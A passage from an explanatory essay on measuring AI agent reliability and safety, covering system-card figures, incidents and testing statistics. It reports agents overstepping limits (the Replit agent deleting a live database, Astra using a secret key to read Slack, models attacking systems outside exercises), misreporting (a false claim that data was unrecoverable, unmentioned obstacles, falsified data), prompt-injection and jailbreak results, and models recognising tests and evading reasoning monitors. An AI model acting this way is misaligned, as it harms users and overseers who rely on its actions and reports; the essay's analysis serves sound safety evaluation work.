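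The fruit fly study suggests that agents correct their mistakes more reliably when they have a score to check their work against. When locating body points, the agents had labelled examples and a score to improve. Every trial with more than one attempt ended with a better solution than it began with, and in nine of 11 the agent submitted the best one it had found. When tracking flies, the agents had no score and had to judge their own results. In six of eight trials they submitted something worse than an earlier version, and in four they submitted something worse than their first attempt. They often looked at images of the tracking, but they misread obvious faults or explained them away. An agent's repair rate may therefore depend on the task as much as on the model.

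Even without repair, the product rule sets no fixed limit on task length. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of completing 138. Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models carry out long plans and stressed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. They also found that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its earlier ones are still in the text it is working from, so a step's accuracy depends on the steps before it.

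Meyerson and colleagues (2025) showed how far careful design can push the limit. Their system completed a task of more than a million steps without an error by splitting it into tiny pieces and having language models vote on each one. To have a 95% chance of getting through a million steps, a system can make an error in no more than about one step in 20 million. If single answers are wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among five is wrong about 0.12% of the time, which would still spoil more than 1,000 steps. A vote among 21 is wrong about once in a billion. (These are illustrative figures for a simple majority vote.)

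The task, a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi, suited this method unusually well. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A known rule determines each move from the current position and the previous move, so solving the puzzle requires no planning. Each piece of the task is short, which avoids the trouble that Zhao's models had with long inputs. Each piece also has exactly one right answer, so a program can easily count the votes.

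Voting would still not remove mistakes that the models share. If one in 1,000 wrong answers were an error that every voter made, a million steps would contain about 50 such errors. Zhao also tried the Tower of Hanoi, with a different model and set-up, and found that failures concentrated on one systematic error. More votes would not have removed that error.

Meyerson and colleagues' result therefore disproves the claim that long tasks must fail in practice, at least when people can specify the steps in advance and compare the answers exactly. Much of the work people want to give agents doesn't meet these conditions. In the fruit fly analysis, the agents had to decide how to track the flies, and two good programs could produce slightly different tracks, so a vote between programs would first need a rule for deciding when two tracks agree.

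### Several agents working together

Companies can also divide a job among several agents. Whether this reduces errors depends on how they arrange the work. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a three-step chain with one agent per step is right 73% of the time, while a majority vote of all three on a single step is right 97% of the time.

Real systems also have problems that this arithmetic leaves out. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven multi-agent systems. It found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. A single agent using the same model often did better than several agents working together. The recorded runs don't provide a general rate at which one agent's mistakes spread to the others.

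Zhang points out that a single false statement can pass through a whole chain of agents, and that agents can interfere with each other when they share data. Suppose two agents both read that a shop has ten lamps in stock. Each sells one and records that nine are left, although the true number is eight. Both did the subtraction correctly, so a test of either agent alone would show no error, and a more accurate model would make the same mistake. Databases have long prevented this by making one sale finish before the next can change the same record.

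## What safety claims about AI models leave out

An agent that fails at its task usually wastes someone's time. An agent can also do harm, for example by helping a criminal, leaking a file or deleting a database. Developers test for such behaviour and publish the results in system cards, but most of these results are claims about the model rather than the whole system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable model at the time, contains many such figures. OpenAI explains many of their limits in the card, but people tend to leave out the explanations when they quote the numbers.

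### Refusing harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model help with something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI notes that attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the results a better guide to new attacks.

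OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the product's other safeguards, such as classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous answers, so the product should be harder to jailbreak than the model alone. But someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, start again, or try another company's model.

A model's refusal figure can depend heavily on which requests are used to test it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model Sol responded acceptably to 94.8% of a set of difficult requests for sexual content. OpenAI had built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 5.2% failure rate doesn't measure how often Sol breaks the rules in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had Sol write a new final reply to each. About 0.07% of those replies contained forbidden sexual content, roughly a seventieth of the failure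 rate on the difficult set. Most of the difference probably comes from what users ask.

A harmful plan can also consist of requests that each look innocent. The Astra card describes tests in which no single message reveals that a user intends violence or self-harm, although the whole conversation can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. A refusal rate for single requests can't measure how well these systems work.

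### Resisting hidden instructions

An agent that reads web pages, e-mails and documents may find instructions that a stranger has planted there, an attack called prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. Their success rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 476.

These tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that was also used in Astra's training. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran a separate evaluation with 1,810 attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded at least once, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

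The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks must also have been more likely to succeed on each attempt. A buyer who saw only the 99.79% figure would not know how many attempts the test allowed or who designed the attacks.

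The risk to a particular company also depends on what its agent reads. An agent that reads only the company's own manuals will rarely encounter a planted instruction, while one that answers e-mail from the public may encounter many. Someone who finds an attack that works can reuse it against every company whose agent runs on the same model. Those companies would then have a common-cause failure, even if they had no other connection.

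The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent can read confidential contracts but cannot send anything outside the company. A planted instruction might fool it completely without causing a leak. If the company later lets the agent send e-mail, the same instruction could expose every contract, even though the model and its score have not changed.

### Acting improperly in simulated work

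OpenAI tested whether agents overstep their authority by having its models do office tasks in realistic applications for e-mail, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but always had a safe solution. The table shows the share of tests that had improper outcomes, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user for approval.

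| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improper outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced Sol's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made less difference to Astra because Astra made fewer mistakes. OpenAI's users get the policy by default, but a business that builds its own agent on the same model can write a different one. The policy also relies partly on users to prevent mistakes, which they won't do if they approve everything without reading it.

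OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in real work by having it redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model imitated the tools, and an AI monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags rated 3 or higher (0.063%), and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

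In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from the service and used it to read Slack messages. The harm in such a case depends on what the key opens, which the monitor's rating may not capture. In another case, Astra changed a safeguard on a company's live software to carry out an urgent request.

With only 34 flags, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09% through chance alone. The rate also depends on how severe a flag must be for OpenAI to count it, because Astra received milder flags on 13.62% of tasks. The monitor judged misbehaviour largely from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor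 missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI warns against reading the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the agent for different work.

The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the model Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

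In a similar test by OpenAI, Astra never attacked a decoy placed outside its assigned target, while Sol did 55.4% of the time. The zero was accurate for that test, but anyone who took it as Astra's general rate of going out of bounds would have been badly wrong about the AISI's exercises. OpenAI gives a similar warning in its card.

### What one improper action in 10,000 can do

If an agent takes one improper action in every 10,000 tasks and customers give it a million tasks a day, it will take about 100 improper actions a day. The rate doesn't measure how much harm those actions do.

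Suppose an agent's model makes one error in every 10,000 actions, which amounts to 100 errors a day, and each error is an attempt to delete a customer's records. The harm at that error rate depends on what the agent can access and whether deletions can be undone. If the agent can only read records, all 100 attempts fail. If it can delete records but they stay recoverable for 30 days, and customers notice 95 of the deletions in time, five customers a day lose their records. If deletion is immediate and permanent, 100 customers a day do. If the agent can also access a database shared by 1,000 customers, a single deletion there could affect about ten times as many people as the other 99 combined.

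Rabanser and colleagues propose a safety score that combines the frequency and severity of violations. An AI judge rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. An agent with low-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.9975, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 0.25% of tasks. A company might accept the low-severity violations but not the high-severity ones, especially if those were irreversible.

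The GPT-5.6 card includes a test of one kind of damage, in which an agent has to finish a task without overwriting changes that a user has made in the meantime. Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases and also completed the task correctly in 44%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the 17% failure rate doesn't predict how often Sol would overwrite changes in ordinary use. A user might lose a few minutes to an overwrite if the product saves every earlier version of a file, but could lose a week's work if it doesn't.

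### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app, documented the deletion in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

| Link | What happened | What could have helped |
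|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes | The instruction was already clear |
| Model | The agent ran a command that deleted the data | A model that followed the instruction |
| Permissions | The agent could change the live database | A separate database for development |
| Approval | No person had to approve the command | A required confirmation |
| Report | The agent said the data could not be restored | A direct check of the recovery system |
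| Recovery | Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked | This link worked |

The agent had valid access throughout, so it would have passed a password check. A better model might have obeyed the freeze, but a separate development database would have protected the live data from this command whichever model the agent used.

The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the data was gone, he might never have tried the rollback that restored it. A test that counted only destructive actions would have recorded the deletion but missed the false report.

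Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both measures change the product around the model, but the model had also failed by not following a clear instruction. The agent later gave explanations for its behaviour, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

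### When the test environment is the weak link

Permissions can also be wrong without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models were off, as is standard in such tests.

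These incidents also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one for every 47,000. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four, with no others of similar or greater severity. That is one for every 120 million, but the lower rate doesn't mean the models were safer than the first search suggested, because the wider search deliberately covered many kinds of work, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

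### The same model with different instructions

OpenAI's next release shows how a change in the product can alter a model's measured behaviour. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions.

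Both the original omission rate and the reduced one can be accurate, but the reduced rate applies to the model working in Codex with those instructions. A company that connects the same model to its own software may get the higher rate unless it writes similar instructions. Instructions that work in a coding agent might also work less well in an agent that handles insurance claims.

An unreported obstacle also weakens the review meant to catch errors. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 financial reports, 50 of which lack a file it needed, and it mentions the missing file in only 40 of them. A reviewer knows to check those 40, but the other ten look like the 950 complete reports, so the reviewer would have to look for missing data in all 960 to find them. An agent can therefore take fewer improper actions and still make a company's final reports less accurate.

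### When a model recognises a test

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards in detail, notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the system card reported more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer model was better at evading some monitors that read its reasoning. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores for successive models as a sign that developers are losing ground.

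Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in half of its test runs and in 1% of real tasks, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, while the real rate is 0.99%. If it instead suspects a test in 99% of test runs, they will measure 0.01%, about a hundredth of the real rate. The measured rate is then 50 times lower than before, although the model behaves the same in real use.

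Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for its work.

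OpenAI tried to determine whether Astra behaved better than Sol in simulated Codex tasks because it had improved or because it recognised the tests. When OpenAI kept only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness caused the improvement, but the method can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing that down. A model that suspects a test can also behave worse than usual if it takes more risks because it believes nothing is real. The AISI could not tell how far this affected its own results.

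### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can go beyond single scores and argue that a model is safe in the setting where people use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts this for the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

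Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that if a model did try to cause harm, monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophe. This argument covers much more of the system than a refusal rate does, because it includes the safeguards around the model.

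In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

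The reason a model's risk is judged low matters for the next model. If monitors catch dangerous behaviour, a more capable model might still be safe as long as the monitors keep up. But if risk is low because the model can't yet carry out a catastrophic plan, that protection shrinks with every gain in ability. In that case, a company that applied the same "low" rating to its next model would be relying on a limit it was working to remove.

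Several of Anthropic's safety claims could fail from a single cause. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises tests could hide an ability during one test and a bad tendency during another. Protections such as strict limits on access don't depend on whether the model recognises a test.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was checking the text. The review is therefore useful evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument, but METR did not independently test the models for it.

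### Whether safety belongs to the model

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of models, because a model lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal e-mails people to trick them into revealing a password. A request for a persuasive e-mail could come from a criminal or a marketing department, and the model has no information about which. The text could be identical in both cases, and the harm comes from a link that someone adds later. A developer could make the model refuse to write any persuasive e-mails, but this would block far more honest users than criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as in the filters that scan incoming mail.

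Zhang makes a similar argument about errors that involve no bad intent. Suppose a user asks how many accounts had contact with a suspicious one, and the database returns a page of 100 out of 343. If the database doesn't report the total or indicate that the page is incomplete, even a perfect model can't detect that 100 is the wrong answer. A better database interface would fix the problem.

Some dangers come from the model itself. In OpenAI's decoy test, Sol attacked the decoy in more than half of its runs, while Astra never did. Both faced the same kind of exercise under the same conditions, so their surroundings can't explain the difference. A business could reasonably prefer Astra for similar work, even though it couldn't predict from either figure how often an attack would happen in its own product.

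Dangerous abilities are also worth assessing in the model itself. OpenAI gives Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating assumes "the right tools and access", so Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even this danger depends on more than the model. But many people can get ordinary software tools, while few models have this ability. When the model supplies the scarce part, it makes sense to assess and restrict the model. If a model lacks the ability altogether, most products built on it will lack it too, unless another tool or model supplies it.

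Developers can't test every use of a model, so they have good reason to publish results for the model alone. OpenAI replays past conversations, which brings its tests closer to actual use. It can do this for its own products, but it would need other companies' records to test their products the same way.

Safeguards outside the model can also make a system safer than its model, so a poor model score doesn't prove that a product is unsafe. OpenAI describes the protections around GPT-5.6 as "more than the sum of its parts". Suppose a model helps with 5% of harmful requests, and a separate filter blocks 90% of the dangerous answers. Only 0.5% of the requests then succeed. If the disguised wording that gets a request past the model also gets the answer past the filter half of the time, 2.5% succeed, still half the model's own rate. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want defences outside the model.

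The disagreement is sharper over which defence should come first. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls aligning the model its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. This order suits a danger that begins with the agent's own actions, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning becomes less useful if the agent learns to hide it. Phishing is different because the model may behave exactly as its developer intended but lack information that the sender has.

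The Replit deletion would not have happened if the model had obeyed the freeze or if the agent had lacked permission to change the database. The permission would have been easier to verify, because an engineer can check in minutes whether an account can delete a live database. Showing that a model very rarely deletes data would take tens of thousands of test runs, as with the airport scanner.

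## What evidence would support a claim about the whole system

The most direct way to measure a whole system's accuracy is to run it from start to finish on real cases and count the wrong results. Testers don't need to know how the parts' errors combine, because the count already includes their combined effect. The count doesn't show which part went wrong, but supplying correct intermediate results, as in the fruit fly study, can help identify it. How strong a claim the count supports depends mainly on the number of runs.

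### Counting failures from end to end

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, whatever happens on the others. It gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can't conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out any value that would have made such a clean record unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. When *n* is large, the highest value left is

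*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why the airport scanner needed about 30,000 clean screenings to support a claim of one false alarm in 10,000. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the tester would need about 47,000 runs for the same claim. If developers change the system to fix that failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Testers also have to report every trial. When the true failure rate is exactly 3/*n*, one in 20 trials of *n* runs will have no failures by chance, so a company could run 20 trials and publish only a clean one.

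Utah is now running a trial of this kind with real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Doctors take part in the first 100 prescriptions, review each of the next 400 after the AI issues it, and review only a sample after that.

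If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If the first 500 are all correct, it could still be 0.6%. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so it could attract many more than 500 people. Among 50,000 patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions. Most mistakes with an acne cream are probably mild, so 0.6% may be a reasonable limit for one, but it would be too high for a blood thinner.

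The 0.6% is also an average across all patients. Suppose 5% of patients have a different skin condition that looks like acne. Only 25 of the first 500 would belong to this group, and even with no errors in those 25 cases, the error rate for the group could still be about 11%. The early patients may also differ from later ones, and the results from the first 500 cases could stop applying if the model is updated.

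A doctor's review doesn't fully measure the accuracy of the whole system either. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the app and the doctor may rely on the same incomplete form, and neither will detect a problem with the prescription. Only following up with patients would reveal the mistake.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company includes safeguards against some of these problems. It lasts 12 months, and all parties must consent in writing to any change to the safety protocol. Outside auditors vetted by the state can receive anonymised data to check the company's statistics. The company may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, which gives it a reason to look for errors that the reviews miss. The state also says the agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

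An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, divides the evidence differently. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of those that follow. If they find no errors in the first 250, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, twice the limit from 500 cases. But because each class is counted separately, an average over all of them can't obscure a problem with one kind of drug. If doctors then reviewed 3,000 of the next 30,000 renewals and found no errors, the limit would fall to 0.1% for the renewals as a whole, although nine in ten of any errors would have reached patients without a review.

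Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports health law scholar Michelle Mello's concern that there is little information on how well Doctronic's system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the state had received two monthly reports, which focused on core safety measures, according to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

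### Failures too rare to count

Some failures must be much rarer than one in 10,000. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a test to show that a system meets this target would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that no statistical method avoids the need for such long tests.

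Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate should believe after a system has run for a time *t* without failing. The chance that it survives a further time *s* is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. For a 99% chance, it would need to have already run for 99,000 hours without a failure, which is more than 11 years.

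AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one way, because a developer can run thousands of them at once. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past tasks could have supported an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on the rate of any failure that never appeared. But the tools in that replay were simulated, and nobody can give an agent control of a real power grid to see whether it causes a catastrophe. Runs also count only if they include the conditions in which the failure would happen, so testers can't learn from a million ordinary days how a hospital's agent will behave on the day two hospitals merge their records.

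Engineers still need evidence about the components when a failure is too rare to measure by testing the whole system. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to issue a dangerous command and a separate filter to let it through, and each does so at most once in 10,000 times. Testers can support each figure with 30,000 runs without a failure. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is at most one in 100 million. Showing that by testing the whole system would take 300 million runs without a failure.

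Most of that gain depends on the two parts failing independently. If 1% of their failures share a cause, both fail together about once in a million times, which is 100 times as often as if they were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing can't establish independence at this level, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Someone has to argue for it based on how the parts work, for instance because the filter uses different information from the model. Engineers call a full argument of this kind, with its supporting evidence, a safety case.

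### Fault trees and unsafe interactions

Engineers have two well-known ways to combine evidence about parts into an argument about the whole system. The older is the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts from a harmful outcome and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the outcome, the analyst can estimate its probability by adding theirs, as long as they are small. If several failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

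In a hypothetical clinic, an agent reads a patient's record and drafts an order for medicine. A nurse checks each draft against the record before the agent sends it to the pharmacy. The table gives invented figures for a fault tree whose harmful outcome is a wrong order reaching the pharmacy.

| Cause | Errors per 10,000 orders | Left if the nurse catches 90% of every kind | Left if the nurse can't catch outdated records |
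|---|---|---|---|
| The record is out of date | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| The agent misreads the record | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent drafts the wrong dose | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| The order goes out under the wrong name after the check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 81 | 9 | 54 |

The better estimate is 54 wrong orders, because the nurse, like the warehouse clerk, can't tell from a record that it is out of date. An analyst who applied the nurse's 90% to every cause would estimate only nine. The tree also shows where to spend money. Phoning patients would lower the total from 54 to 29 if it caught half of the outdated records, while halving both of the agent's errors would lower it only to 52.5.

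Leveson, an engineer, developed a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws a diagram of which people and components control what, then considers how each command could cause harm. A controller might fail to give a command when it is needed, or might give it in the wrong situation, too early, too late or in the wrong order. The command might also last too long or stop too soon.

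In the clinic, the command that matters most is "send the order". Suppose the agent reads the record at 9:00 and passes the nurse a draft order with a copy of the record attached. At 9:05 a doctor sees a new blood test and stops the medicine. At 9:10 the nurse sees that the draft matches the attached copy and approves it. The agent then orders a medicine that the patient should no longer take. The record was correct at every moment, the agent read it correctly, and the nurse did the check as instructed, so a fault tree made only of broken parts would have no branch for this case. An analyst using STPA would find it through the question about timing, and could then add a rule that the agent must read the record again just before it sends anything.

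Nowaczyk gives a reason to expect such problems in agents. He writes that when systems combine fast automatic reactions with slower planning, failures usually come from poor coordination, such as unclear authority between the two layers, rather than from either layer alone. This is an engineer's general judgement, not a count of failures. The reused track number on the Vincennes, if that explanation is right, would have been a coordination failure of this kind.

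STPA provides no probabilities, so the clinic can't use it to estimate whether the 9:05 problem will happen once a week or once in ten years. Analysts also can't know that they have thought of everything, though the same is true of a fault tree. Leveson has long objected to giving software a failure probability, because a program does what its code specifies every time and the mistake is usually in what people asked for. That objection is weaker for a language model, which can draft an order correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so testers can measure a rate. After finding the timing problem with STPA, the clinic could check its logs to see how often a record changes between reading and sending, then add the result to the fault tree.

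### What a proof covers

When a system passes all *n* tests, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 3/*n*. A mathematical proof can rule out the failures it covers entirely, if its conditions hold. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use as components. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

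EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, where existing test programs feed random data into the libraries to try to make them crash. The proofs establish that these programs finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 MB. Testing could not have covered all of these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified every proof.

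But the proofs concern a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a type of chip called RISC-V. Most phones and laptops have other chips, and many programs do several things at once. An application may also call parts of a library that none of the 239 entry points reach. A library could also satisfy the proof without doing its job, like the program that always returns an empty list. Concluding that a product is secure because Claude "proved 123 libraries secure" would again treat a claim about the parts as a claim about the whole, even if the parts were perfect.

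Proofs also depend on things that nobody has proved. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a checker confirmed them. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that the checker has to take on trust, which define what "secure" means and how the chip behaves. That is a large improvement on having to trust 6.5 million lines. If people made one undetected mistake per 1,000 trusted lines, though, there would still be 26. (Many mistakes of this kind would make a proof impossible rather than wrongly allow it, so fewer would matter.)

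*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test that fed random inputs to a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, that had been proved correct. One input exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The proof about zlib was correct, but the overflow was in the runtime beneath it, the supporting software that runs programs written in the language Lean.

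Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude express some of the company's code in mathematical form, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this a very effective way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells that kind of expertise, but the zlib case supports their view.

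For the clinic's agent, a proof could establish that the software around the model never sends an order without an approval, or that it always rereads the record before sending one. A fault tree could then treat those failures as impossible, as long as the real system met the proof's conditions. No proof could cover the model's choice of medicine, because nobody could write down a mathematical definition of the right medicine for every patient.

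### The test is a chain as well

All the measured figures in such an argument come from tests, and a test of an agent has several parts. Somebody writes the tasks, a language model often plays the customer, and a program or another model grades the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the flaws in these three parts compound. If the tasks lose 30% of what they should measure, the simulated customer loses 20% and the grader loses 25%, the test captures 42% of what it should (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

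Caban presents this as a conceptual model rather than a theorem. The 42% is the product of three quantities, including how well the tasks match the intended skill and how often graders agree, so it doesn't measure a share of actual cases. Caban declines to calculate the product for any of the best-known benchmarks because none has a suitable figure for its grader. The evidence about the separate links is more useful than the product.

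An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that does nothing passes whenever the right outcome is no change, as when a customer isn't entitled to a refund. In OSWorld's Chrome browser tasks, by contrast, broken checks made agents look 28% worse than they were.

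Simulated customers behave differently from real ones. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real people. They overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single score would be less reliable for some users than for others.

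Graders can make the same mistake every time. A program that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Caban cites a comparison that measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This kind of word-matching scored 0.05, a single language model 0.57, three models together 0.43, and two people compared with each other 0.84.

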